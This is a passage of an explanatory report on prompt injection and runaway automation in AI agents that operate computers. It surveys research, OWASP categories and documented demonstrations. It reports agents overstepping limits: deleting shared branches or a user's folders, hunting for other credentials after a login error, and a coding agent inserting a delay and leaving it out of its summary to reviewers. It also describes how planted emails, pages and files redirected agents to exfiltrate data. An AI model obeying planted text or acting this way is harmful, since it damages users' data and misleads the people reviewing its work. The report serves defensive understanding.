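# Prompt injection and runaway automation in AI agents that act on a user's computer

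## How an agent acts on a computer and how its actions go wrong

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that runs in a loop with software tools and chooses each action based on what it has read so far. A computer-use agent works on an ordinary computer through the screen, a web browser, files or the command line (where a user types commands instead of clicking). The user asks for a result, and the agent decides which steps to take, such as opening folders, reading pages and sending messages. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish instructions for building such agents on their models.

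Because an agent acts on a computer, its failures can affect people's files, accounts or colleagues, and some are irreversible. In prompt injection, the model treats text from someone other than the user or the developer as an instruction. Usually an attacker has planted that text in a web page, email or file that the agent reads while working, which is called indirect prompt injection. Runaway automation involves no attacker. The agent takes a series of reasonable-looking steps that lead to a result its user did not intend.

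### The agent loop

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Computer use tool* describes the cycle that such an agent repeats, using the example of a request to save a picture of a cat to the desktop.

1. The user types the request.
2. An ordinary program, which the developer has written around the model, sends the model that request together with the developer's own instructions and a list of available tools. All the text and images that the model has before it at this point make up its context.
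3. The model replies. If the task needs an action, the reply holds one or more tool calls, each a request for a single action: take a screenshot, type some words, click at a point 512 pixels across and 742 down.
4. The program carries out those actions on the computer. The model has no connection of its own to the machine.
5. The program adds the results to the context (a new screenshot, the contents of a file, an error message) and calls the model again, which chooses its next step.

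The cycle ends when the model replies without a tool call or when the program reaches a set number of rounds, which is ten in Anthropic's sample code. OpenAI's *Computer use* and Google's *Computer use* describe much the same cycle. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, by Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), divides the cycle into perception, context integration, reasoning, action and feedback.

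The user doesn't need to do anything while the loop runs. One reply can also contain several tool calls, which Anthropic calls a batch, and a batch can finish a multi-step job before the model replies again. Anthropic therefore advises developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to ask before each call rather than once per reply.

Much of the trouble starts at step 5. Content from a stranger's web page enters the same context as the user's request, and the model does not always keep the two apart. Anthropic warns in its documentation that its model, Claude, will in some circumstances follow commands in a web page or an image even when they conflict with the user's instructions. Errors can also arise at this step without an attacker. According to the same documentation, Claude sometimes assumes that an action worked without checking. If the action failed, Claude then chooses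 its next one based on a wrong idea of the computer's state.

### Screens, pages and commands

An agent that works by screenshot can use almost any program a person can use. It receives an image of the screen and responds with mouse movements and keystrokes; Anthropic's toolset has 17 such actions. Jones and colleagues point out that the screen may change between the screenshot and the click, so that the click lands on something else, but the computer still carries it out. Small print may be illegible at the size the model receives, which is why Anthropic includes a zoom action. Anything on the screen can enter the model's context, including words inside a picture.

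Inside a browser, an agent can instead work with the page's structure, meaning the headings, links and form fields that the browser builds from the page's code. It can then select a button directly instead of aiming at a spot on an image. Anthropic recommends its separate browser tool for tasks that stay inside web pages. However, a page's code also contains text that most visitors never see, such as the written descriptions attached to images, which Jones and colleagues list among the channels an attacker can use.

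On the command line, an agent sends and receives text instead of working from screenshots. This is fast and exact, but a single command can move or erase thousands of files without a confirmation dialogue. Agents that write software do most of their work this way, and the contents of every file they open go into their context.

An agent can use several of these methods together. The first code sample in Anthropic's documentation gives the model screen control, a command-line tool and a text editor in one request. Limiting what an agent may click does little if it can type the equivalent command.

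### Why the agent holds its user's permissions

Operating systems grant permissions to accounts, and websites grant them to signed-in sessions. Neither usually checks whether a person or a program made a click. An agent that a user starts in their own account can therefore open and delete whatever the user can. Broad access is also convenient, since an agent needs access to a person's mailbox to answer their email.

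Jones and colleagues describe a typical set-up in which the agent works in a trusted session with the user's login cookies, the small records that let a website recognise someone who has signed in. The agent does not have to sign in again between tasks, and it acts with the user's full privileges, including those over payments and account settings. This set-up is an assumption of their threat model, not a finding from a survey of products. They tested mainly Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, and report similar behaviour in several other unnamed agents.

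Anthropic tells developers to run its computer-use tool in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. But an agent that tidies a user's real folders needs access to them, which removes much of the sandbox's protection.

Borrowed permissions also make an agent's actions hard to trace afterwards. Jones and colleagues note that other systems cannot reliably tell the agent's actions from the user's, so a log shows a legitimate user doing something the account allows. Credentials can also pass from one agent to another. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives the hypothetical case of a coding assistant with a powerful access token for GitHub, a site where developers store code. The token leaks to a less privileged agent when the assistant hands over a task, and an attacker can then make a private code store public by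 sending a request to that second agent. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, because it uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous.

- **Overeager action.** The agent has the user's goal right and takes a step towards it that the user never authorised. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials, when it could have asked.
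- **Honest mistake.** The agent has a false belief about what its action will affect. It takes a shared resource for a test copy, say, or a colleague's branch (a separate line of work on the same code) for its own. A short name for this is mistaken scope.
- **Prompt injection.** Instructions planted in a file, web page or tool result turn the agent from the user's task to the attacker's.
- **A misaligned model.** The agent pursues a goal of its own.

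This report uses "runaway automation", which is not Anthropic's term, for both overeager action and honest mistakes, because both start from the user's own request and neither needs an attacker. The two can be hard to tell apart because either can produce the same command. In another entry in the log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete the matches. The deletion was overeager if the agent had registered that colleagues might depend on those branches, but a mistake about scope if it took them for the user's own leftovers.

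An investigator can establish prompt injection by finding the planted text in the context, and an overstep by comparing the action with the request. Showing that a model has a goal of its own takes more than a single incident, such as a deleted database. The evidence would have to show the model pursuing the same end in many sessions, including some where that end did not serve anyone who had given the model instructions.

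Anthropic writes of this fourth cause, "We don't currently see this in practice", and adds that it evaluates every model for it before release. This is a developer's judgement of its own products from the period of Claude Opus 4.6, and the company's current documentation uses Claude Opus 5.5. The statement is therefore weak evidence about later models and almost no evidence about other companies' models.

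Anthropic also argues that the defence in all four cases is to block the action, whatever the cause. That seems right just before a command runs. Earlier in the loop, the cause does matter, because a filter that scans incoming files for planted instructions can't catch a problem that began with a vague request from the user.

### OWASP's categories

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community whose "top ten" lists many security teams use as a baseline. It released its current list for agents, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, on 9 December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes each category in a line, and the middle column below follows those descriptions. The right-hand column is an inference from them, since neither OWASP nor Anthropic maps one scheme to the other.

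| OWASP category | What it covers | Nearest of Anthropic's causes |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Injected instructions or poisoned content redirect the agent | Prompt injection |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent puts a legitimate tool to harmful use, for instance after an ambiguous instruction or a manipulated result | Overeager action, honest mistake or prompt injection |
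| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Delegated trust or inherited credentials open access that nobody authorised | Overeager action or prompt injection |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone has tampered with a tool, plug-in or update that the agent relies on | Prompt injection, or ordinary software compromise |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Code that the agent writes or runs has unintended effects | Honest mistake or prompt injection |
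| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored material biases later choices | Prompt injection with a delay |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, intercepts or alters messages between agents | Prompt injection through another agent |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads across agents and systems | Any |
| ASI09 Human–agent trust exploitation | A user's trust in the agent leads to an unsafe approval | None; the weak point is the person |
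| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent drifts, or an attacker compromises it, and it does harm beyond its intended scope | Misaligned model or prompt injection |

OWASP classifies failures mostly by the part of the system that fails, so the same cause appears in several categories and runaway automation has no category of its own. It is split among tool misuse, unexpected code execution and cascading failures. Microsoft does describe the problem in its introduction, noting that a system can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would be unlikely to approve.

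The last row shows that a label can imply a goal behind an agent's action. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists an incident in which an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a database under rogue agents, and refers to misalignment and concealment. Anthropic's scheme would classify the same deletion as overeager action or an honest mistake unless there was evidence of a goal behind it.

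OWASP's separate list for language-model applications in general includes *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, which covers damaging actions whether the model malfunctions through its own error or because of an injection. The entry traces these actions to too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the entry rose from sixth place to third in the list's 2026 edition. The new ranking draws on 6,639 recorded incidents, but they make up only a quarter of the weight. Security practitioners' opinion makes up the rest, so the rise is better evidence of what worries them than of how often agents do damage.

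### One request, two ways to fail

Suppose a user asks an agent with file access and a mail account to tidy their downloads folder and email them a summary. The agent first lists the folder. Many of the file names don't indicate what is inside, so it opens some of the files.

One of the PDFs came from a stranger's website and contains a paragraph that an attacker planted for AI agents to read. The file-reading tool returns that paragraph with the rest of the document, which adds it to the model's context. If the model treats it as an instruction, the attacker needs no further access, because the agent is already allowed to read documents and send mail. The agent could email the user's tax return to an outside address. Security engineers call this exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it. The earlier file listing could also have carried an instruction,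 because file names are text too.

An agent can make an unprompted error because the word "tidy" leaves open whether it may delete anything. Most people would expect it to sort the files into subfolders. An agent that also erases old installers and apparent duplicates, then empties the bin to free space, has been overeager. An agent might also mistake a synchronised subfolder that the user shares with a team for a private copy and clear it out. The synchronisation service then removes the files from everyone else's computer. Because every command succeeds, no error message comes back to the context, and the agent reports in its emailed summary that the folder is tidy.

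Sotiropoulos uses nearly the same task to illustrate an attack. A tool accepts requests to clean out old items and provide a summary, and an attacker's input leads the agent to count valid records as old. The agent deletes them, then sends the summary and the affected data outside. Someone who noticed only the missing records could not tell whether an attacker had caused the deletion or the agent had misjudged which records were old.

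### Many tries

A small chance of failure grows with repetition. If one try fails with probability *p*, it goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tries all go well with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each try independently has a *p* = 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure in *n* = 100 tries is about 63%, and it passes 50% at the 69th try. Cutting *p* to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 tries to about 10%, but over 1,000 tries it is again about 63%. The calculation is the same whether the tries are an attacker's attempts on one agent or a user's routine jobs.

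Real tries are not independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the risk. Some failures depend on a shared circumstance. If an agent goes wrong only for the one user in a hundred whose downloads folder contains a team folder, and goes wrong for that user every time, then a hundred runs for a randomly chosen user carry a 1% risk of failure, not the 63% the formula gives. But an attacker who sees an attempt fail can revise it to suit the defence (an adaptive attack), so *p* rises from one try to the next and the formula gives too low a figure.

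The steps within a single task depend closely on one another. In Anthropic's example of a batch of actions, the agent clicks on a field and then types, and the text goes into whatever the click selected. Anthropic therefore tells developers to stop a batch at the first action that fails. This stops the batch if a click returns an error, but not if a delete command runs without error on the wrong folder.

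## How planted text redirects an agent

The planted paragraph in the stranger's PDF does harm only if the model treats it as an instruction. A person reading the file would know that the stranger has no authority over their mailbox, but a language model can't tell as reliably because it receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of the PDF as one sequence.

### Where the name comes from

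In September 2022 Riley Goodside, a data scientist, showed publicly that text typed into an application built on OpenAI's GPT-3 could make the model ignore the developer's instructions and follow the typed text instead. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, named the problem "prompt injection" that month. He took the name from SQL injection, an attack in which text entered in a web form runs as a command in the site's database (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). Others may have come up with the name separately, as a passage from The Economist in Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* credits him "and others independently".

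Willison complains that many people now use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to produce something its maker forbids. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses the maker, whereas the victim of a prompt injection is usually the user, whose agent has read a stranger's text. Developers who confuse the two may therefore dismiss injection as somebody else's problem.

In Goodside's demonstrations, the attacker typed directly into the application. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). *SkillShield* (2026), a paper on protecting coding agents, credits them with showing that outside content could lead an application to extract data or run unauthorised commands.

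### One sequence of text

A model reads its context as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Developers divide the sequence with role tags, which label each passage as the developer's rules, the user's message, the model's own reasoning, its reply or the output of a tool. The model is supposed to obey the developer and the user, and to use tool output only as information. But the tags are part of the same sequence, and no separate mechanism stops the model from acting on an instruction in text tagged as tool output. David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that "there is only ever 'next token'".

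Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much role tags affect a model's internal computation. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to predict the tag from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally for each token. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the tags' effect on the activations.

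The researchers then ran the classifier on a short conversation about gardening, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags in place, the classifier gave the passages of model reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% after the researchers removed every tag, and 85% after they put the whole conversation under the user tag. Text written in a reasoning style evidently leaves the same trace as the reasoning tag, and the style outweighed the tag when the two conflicted.

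A larger test came closer to a real injection. The researchers relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output and repeated the measurement on four models. The probability of "user" stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability of "tool" never passed 20%. If the tags governed how the models read the text, the probability of "user" should have fallen to almost zero.

The internal measurement also predicted what an agent did. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise web pages containing a hidden command to send out a private file. They kept the command the same but used 212 templates to vary the wording around it. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly.

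This is a correlation, and wording that resembles a user's might also influence the model in some other way. A second experiment, in which the attack text imitated the model's own reasoning, gives better evidence of cause. The attack succeeded in 61% of attempts. When the researchers had another model rephrase the text, keeping the argument but changing the style, the success rate fell to 10%.

Ye and colleagues conclude that models which resist injections have mostly memorised what known attacks look like, and have not learned to identify where text comes from. They cite a 2025 study in which human testers' attacks succeeded nearly every time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores, and a 2026 study in which models detected injections from shallow cues such as matching words. However, their own measurements cover four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers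 that training sets), so the conclusion is still an extrapolation for the largest current models.

Developer tags also don't fully secure the developer's rules. Using the same method, the researchers found that the model registers text less strongly as developer instructions the further it is from the start of the sequence, and that inserting extra tags made no difference. This may explain an earlier finding that models give long developer instructions less priority.

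### From placement to consequence

In an indirect attack, the attacker only has to plant the text. A test in Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026) shows what happens next. A reporter installed OpenClaw, an open-source assistant agent, on a small computer with fake files and a throwaway email account. The agent used an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 running on the reporter's own hardware. Every five minutes, a scheduled job prompted the agent to summarise unread mail.

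1. Placement. The reporter emailed the account from an address the agent did not know, asking for bank details.
2. Reading. The next scheduled job fetched the message, exactly as the user had asked, and this put the request into the context.
3. Adoption. The model treated the email's request as its new task, where it should only have summarised it.
4. Action. The agent listed the Documents folder, picked out a fake bank statement and attached it to a reply. It already had permission to do both.
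5. Consequence. The statement reached the sender about a minute after the email went out.

The email did not name a file or explain how to send a reply. The agent worked out both, so an attacker can state a goal and leave the method to the agent. The same attack worked on GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. GPT-5 nano, a newer one, read the financial documents but asked for confirmation before going further. One reporter made these few attempts on small, cheap models, so they show how an attack unfolds but not how often one would succeed.

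An attack can fail at any stage. The agent may never open the page, or it may open the page during a task that the planted text doesn't suit. Researchers make different assumptions about how well an attacker can plan for this. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) assumes the attacker is an ordinary participant, such as a vendor or a code contributor, who knows what kinds of decisions a source informs but not the user's exact request. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) assumes a much better-informed attacker, who tailors the text to the specific task and workflow. A success rate from one kind of test is therefore little evidence of the rate in the other.

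### Entry points

Anything an agent reads can carry an injection. The main routes differ in who can write to them and how much the agent trusts them.

- **Web pages.** Anyone can publish a page, and many sites let strangers add reviews or comments to somebody else's. The text need not be legible to a person. Willison describes a 2025 demonstration against a Google coding tool that used lettering one pixel high. For agents that work from screenshots, Jones and colleagues add tooltips and banners, which a filter on the page's text would miss.
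- **Email and invitations.** The attacker needs only an address. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which an emailed invitation let attackers locate a person, take their data and turn on a boiler.
- **Documents.** A PDF or a CV can hold white text on a white background. A colleague may forward it in good faith, so a trusted sender is no guarantee.
- **Repository instruction files.** Many software projects include a file of rules for coding agents to follow. In a test reported in *Your AI, My Shell* (2025), a malicious rule file led GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to change the user's command-line settings without asking. The agent was right to treat the file as instructions, because that is its purpose. The weakness is that developers import such files from people they don't know. Skills, which are installable bundles of instructions and scripts, carry the same risk.
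- **Tool descriptions.** An agent chooses among its tools by reading a short description of each, written by whoever supplied the tool. These descriptions are in the context from the start of the task. *Trojan Horse* (2026) points to a benchmark of poisoned descriptions on 45 real servers that supply tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents.
- **Stored memory.** Some agents save notes for later sessions. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes an attack in which the attacker had no direct access to the memory and only sent the agent queries. The agent saved misleading records and later retrieved them while working for someone else.

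Jones and colleagues found that the agents they tested did not track where an input came from. A false note in memory can therefore look the same as a preference the user actually expressed.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test of whether an agent could be tricked into leaking data. An agent is at risk if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft, because the agent then has no private data to leak, no exposure to the attacker's instructions or no way to send the data out.

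Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three to restrict without making the agent much less useful. An agent can send data out by email, but also by requesting an image or web page whose address contains the stolen data. When researchers demonstrated such thefts in commercial products, the companies usually responded by blocking the route the data had taken.

The trifecta fits the bank-statement test well. The Android Authority reporter then sent another email with a friendly pretext for deleting the whole Documents folder, and the agent deleted it without sending any data off the machine. The attack needed untrusted content and permission to delete, but the agent didn't have to read a private file or send anything. The test agent had all three capabilities, so the reporter did not directly test an agent that can't send data. But removing the ability to send data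 would not have saved the folder, because the deletion didn't use it.

An agent can therefore pass Willison's test and still destroy its user's work. He presents the trifecta as a rule about stolen data, so avoiding the combination protects a user only from theft. Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that restricts outgoing traffic, has a similar limit. OpenAI warns in help text quoted by Willison that an injection "could still affect the behavior or accuracy of a response".

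A different rule, which David C takes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, also covers deletion. While a model processes text from a party, it should have only that party's privileges. A stranger who sends an email has no right to empty a folder, so an agent reading that email should not be able to empty one either.

### Agent data injection

An attacker can also falsify the facts an agent relies on without changing its task. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this agent data injection in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, and class it as a form of indirect prompt injection. Under the narrower definition, in which the model treats planted text as an instruction, it is closely related to indirect prompt injection but not a form of it.

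Their argument starts from a division within the data that a tool returns. When an agent fetches an email, the mail service supplies the sender's address, and the sender controls the body. The address is trusted data and the body is untrusted, but both arrive in the same block of text. Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the trusted data and *U* the untrusted data, and let *M*(*I*, *T*, *U*) be the model's output. The attacker can only add some text *A* to *U*. Ordinary injection succeeds when

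*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

so that the model behaves almost as if the attacker's text were among its instructions. Agent data injection succeeds when

*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

and the model behaves as if a trusted source had supplied the attacker's text.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated three such attacks on real products. In the first, a browser agent summarising product reviews tried to click a button to read more. A planted review had misled it about which button was which, so it clicked "Buy Now" instead. The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's Atlas browser, which labels the parts of a page with random identifiers that an attacker can't predict.

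The other two attacks worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex (from OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (from Google). In one, a user told the agent to apply a fix recommended by a project's maintainer. The agent mistook a stranger's comment for the maintainer's and ran the stranger's command. In the other, the description of a proposed code change contained a false record of a check that the agent had never run, so the agent treated the code as reviewed and merged it. All three agents asked the user for approval before acting, but the reasons they gave were based on the forged information.

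The forgeries work because a model recognises the structure of data by resemblance. An ordinary program accepts a boundary between two records only if the punctuation is exactly right, but a model often accepts punctuation that is only close. This looks like the same weakness that Ye and colleagues measured, where the model infers the source of a passage from features that the passage's writer controls.

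Choi and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that forged data misled them in 31% to 43% of attempts on structured records and in 33% to 100% on web-page data. They also tested an agent built on GPT-5.2 in a simulated workplace. Without added defences, 49.1% of 108 data injections succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 ordinary injections. Part of that gap may come from familiarity, since the ordinary injections belonged to an existing public benchmark and the data injections were new.

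OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports. Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News that the team had not heard of any fix, and the outlet knew of no real attackers using the method. An attacker must also know how an agent formats its stored data, which is easier to find out if the agent is a program the attacker can run on their own computer than if it is a cloud service.

Related attacks make the boundary less clear. In *PIPES* (2026), the attacker controls one component of a tool's response and uses it to distort the agent's picture of its surroundings. *Beyond Instruction Override* covers "task tampering", in which planted content skews a decision within the user's task, such as which option the agent selects. The extreme case is a plain lie, such as the invented experience in CVs that Choi and colleagues mention. A screening model correctly reads this as the applicant's own words,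 so better separation of sources would not help, and someone has to check whether the claim is true.

### When the environment makes an ordinary command harmful

In some attacks, the attacker changes what a command does instead of misleading the model, and the agent runs the command for ordinary reasons. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) describes an altered environment in which apparently normal commands follow a compromised path. For example, a coding agent might run a project's tests after someone has hidden hostile code in the test files. The code would also run if a developer typed the same command.

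*AgentBouncer* (2026) combines 85 attack goals with four routes to make a test set of 340 attacks. Three of the routes rely on text that leads the agent to run something, placed in the task, in a tool's description or alongside a planted script. The fourth is a poisoned repository whose code runs as a side effect of the agent's work, so a filter that looks for injected instructions may find none. Datadog Security Labs describes a more direct case, in which a project's settings can make Codex start a program as soon as the user opens the folder, with no need to trick the model or the user into calling it.

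An injection can also make a later command harmful. Docker, which makes tools for running software in isolation, describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that researchers disclosed in January 2026. Planted text could lead the agent to change settings that other programs inherit, without asking the user. When the developer then approved a routine command, it ran the attacker's code. *MOSAIC* (2026) explains that such attacks are hard to catch because commands pass information to one another through the operating system, while most checks examine a single command.

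The distinction is least clear when an agent follows set-up steps. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* reports a June 2026 demonstration by a Mozilla team, in which routine steps in a clean-looking repository could lead Claude Code to fetch and run hostile code. The agent followed a stranger's text, but a user who asks an agent to set up a project usually wants it to follow the project's instructions. An investigator who searched the agent's context for a suspicious instruction might find only an installation guide.

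### The comparison with SQL injection

Programs use a language called SQL to send commands to databases. SQL injection becomes possible when a program pastes a visitor's text straight into a command, because the database may run part of that text. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the values it uses, so the database cannot treat a value as a command.

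David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads security engineers to expect an equivalent fix. A database handles commands and values differently, and the fix for SQL injection enforces that difference. Training a language model to prefer real instructions, or marking outside text as data, tries to add a similar distinction to a system that has none built in. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

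He prefers to call a model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he thinks it can't be repaired the way a classical confused deputy can. He concludes that developers should assume some attacks will succeed and use ordinary code to limit the damage. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. He also fears a repeat of what happened with SQL, which spread through the web before most sites were protected and was followed by a decade of breaches.

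Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because he saw "the same underlying problem" in the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. The comparison explains how the attack arises, but it is misleading as a guide to fixing it. Willison himself writes that nobody knows how to prevent these attacks with complete reliability, and he considers a product that stops 95% of them a failure by the standards of web security.

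Experiments by Choi and colleagues support David C's view of the remedy. Removing suspicious punctuation from untrusted text cut the success rate of data injection on structured records to 3% or less. But it also reduced the models' accuracy on harmless questions from 81–85% to 68–72%, because links and file paths need the same characters.

His word "inherently" is harder to justify. Ye and colleagues treat how to design models with a firm internal boundary between roles as an open research question, and their results don't rule out such models. Software around the model can also enforce a boundary that the model lacks. In tests by Choi and colleagues, a system that strictly tracked the origin of every piece of data stopped all 108 data injections, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 86.5%.

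## Documented cases of prompt injection

Published cases of prompt injection differ in how much they prove. A researcher who hijacks an agent on their own computer shows that an attack can work on one version of one product. If the vendor then fixes the flaw, it has in effect confirmed the finding. Neither result shows whether criminals use the method, which would take evidence of an attack on someone who had not agreed to a test. Even then, the attack may have failed. Many of the researchers work for companies that sell protection against the attacks they report, which is a good reason to check what happened to actual users.

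### Demonstrations on desktops and in browsers

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, presented an early attack on a computer-use agent at a San Francisco workshop on 15 May 2025. He adapted ClickFix, a scam that uses a web page to trick visitors into running a command on their own computer, supposedly to fix or verify something. Embrace The Red's *AI ClickFix* describes a test on an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and controlled a desktop. The agent clicked the button on the page, opened the command line and ran a command that fetched a script from Rehberger's server. He built a few variations, and nearly all of them worked. The test showed that a scam aimed at people could work on an agent with little change. The post gives no success rate, and Anthropic has replaced that model several times since, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

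Agentic browsers, which have an AI agent built in, soon became a common target. In August 2025, Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib, writing for the browser company Brave, reported an indirect injection in Perplexity's Comet browser. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) cites their report as one of many examples of injections that had already worked against such browsers. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, at the University of Washington, studied how much damage a successful injection could do.

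The same-origin policy stops one website from reading or changing another's content in the same browser, even when one site appears inside another in a frame, as adverts often do. An agent that reads the whole page may read both sites, and a planted instruction could then cause it to copy text from one to the other.

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products on test websites they had built. ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet read frames from a different site, while the agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox did not.

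The researchers completed the theft only in Atlas. In one version, the outer page stole text from a site embedded in it. In the other, an embedded frame stole text from the page around it, as a malicious advert would. They found no working injection for the other three browsers, though they had not tried to develop a sophisticated one. In those three, the main thing preventing the theft was that the model did not follow the page's instructions.

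OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end injection, although the paper calls the Atlas result a full proof of concept. The objection has some basis, because in the basic test of whether an agent would obey a page, the researchers themselves asked the agent to follow the page's instructions. That is easier than getting an agent to follow a stranger's text unasked. Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings. Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox's developers had not replied when the paper came out.

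An injection could expose passwords, since Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome both read passwords that the page displayed as dots. Claude for Chrome could also run its own code inside any page, including frames from other sites, which could let an attacker take or change data there. Roesner and Kohlbrenner therefore advise users to be particularly careful with Claude for Chrome, even though it refused their simple injection.

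The study also describes an attack that needs no instruction. Atlas, Chrome and Comet drew on past conversations about different sites when they answered a question. If one of those sites was a fake bank page, the agent might later give the phone number from that page as the real bank's. The researchers used harmless test pages about a fictional Alice's favourite animals to show that the agents mixed sources, but did not carry out the bank fraud.

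Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reports similar working attacks, including data exfiltration. The security firm withheld the product names because the affected vendors declined coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and a vendor agree on when to publish. Users of those browsers therefore can't tell whether they were exposed.

Zenity, another security firm, presented a prompt injection attack at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas in August 2026. According to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*, the researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link posted on X. Hidden text on the page directed the agent to the user's open WhatsApp session, where it sent the same message to every contact. The message invited each recipient to sign up too, so the attack could spread further if a recipient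 gave the link to a vulnerable agent that was also signed in to WhatsApp. WhatsApp's encryption offered no protection because the agent used the account in the ordinary way.

Zenity also had Atlas add a tablet to the basket of a signed-in Amazon account. OpenAI's safeguards stopped the agent from completing the purchase itself, but they didn't stop it when the researchers had it ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order. Rufus did so without any injection.

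These were two of more than 20 problems that Zenity found in browser products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. Zenity rated Atlas the best protected of those it tested, and had reported its findings to OpenAI in January. OpenAI said that it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year and that the same protections covered browsing in its newer ChatGPT app. It had already scheduled Atlas to close on 9 August. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI's current products, though the other vendors' browsers remain in use.

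Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude for Chrome in July 2026. Any other browser extension could fake the user's click on one of nine built-in tasks and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This happened silently if the user had turned on a setting that lets the agent act without asking. Claude for Chrome failed to check that the click was genuine, which is an ordinary software bug with an ordinary fix. The flaw can be mistaken for prompt injection, but exploiting it did not require planted text to persuade the model.

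### Demonstrations on coding agents

A successful injection can make a coding agent run a program immediately. The Hacker News (2026) reported a July demonstration that used a README, the introductory text file found in almost every software project. The agent read the file, mistook a script it mentioned for part of the task, and ran the script without warning the user. Earlier attacks had mostly relied on configuration files, which make Claude Code ask whether the user trusts the folder. Anthropic had issued three patches for that kind of attack in six months, but none covered READMEs.

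The June 2026 Mozilla demonstration on Claude Code started from a clean-looking repository. eWeek reports that the set-up steps ended with a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the developer's machine remotely.

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how the company's security testers built a small project that depended on a malicious code library. During setup in OpenAI's Codex, the library wrote a false instruction file for the agent. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the developer's program and left the change out of its summary for reviewers. OpenAI accepted the report but concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised library.

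OpenAI is right that the attacker could already run code, since the malicious library ran before the agent read anything. But that code ran in a temporary environment with no internet access. The agent put the sabotage into the project's permanent source code and wrote the summary a person would use to check it. OpenAI's comparison omits this added risk to the review.

### Flaws that vendors fixed

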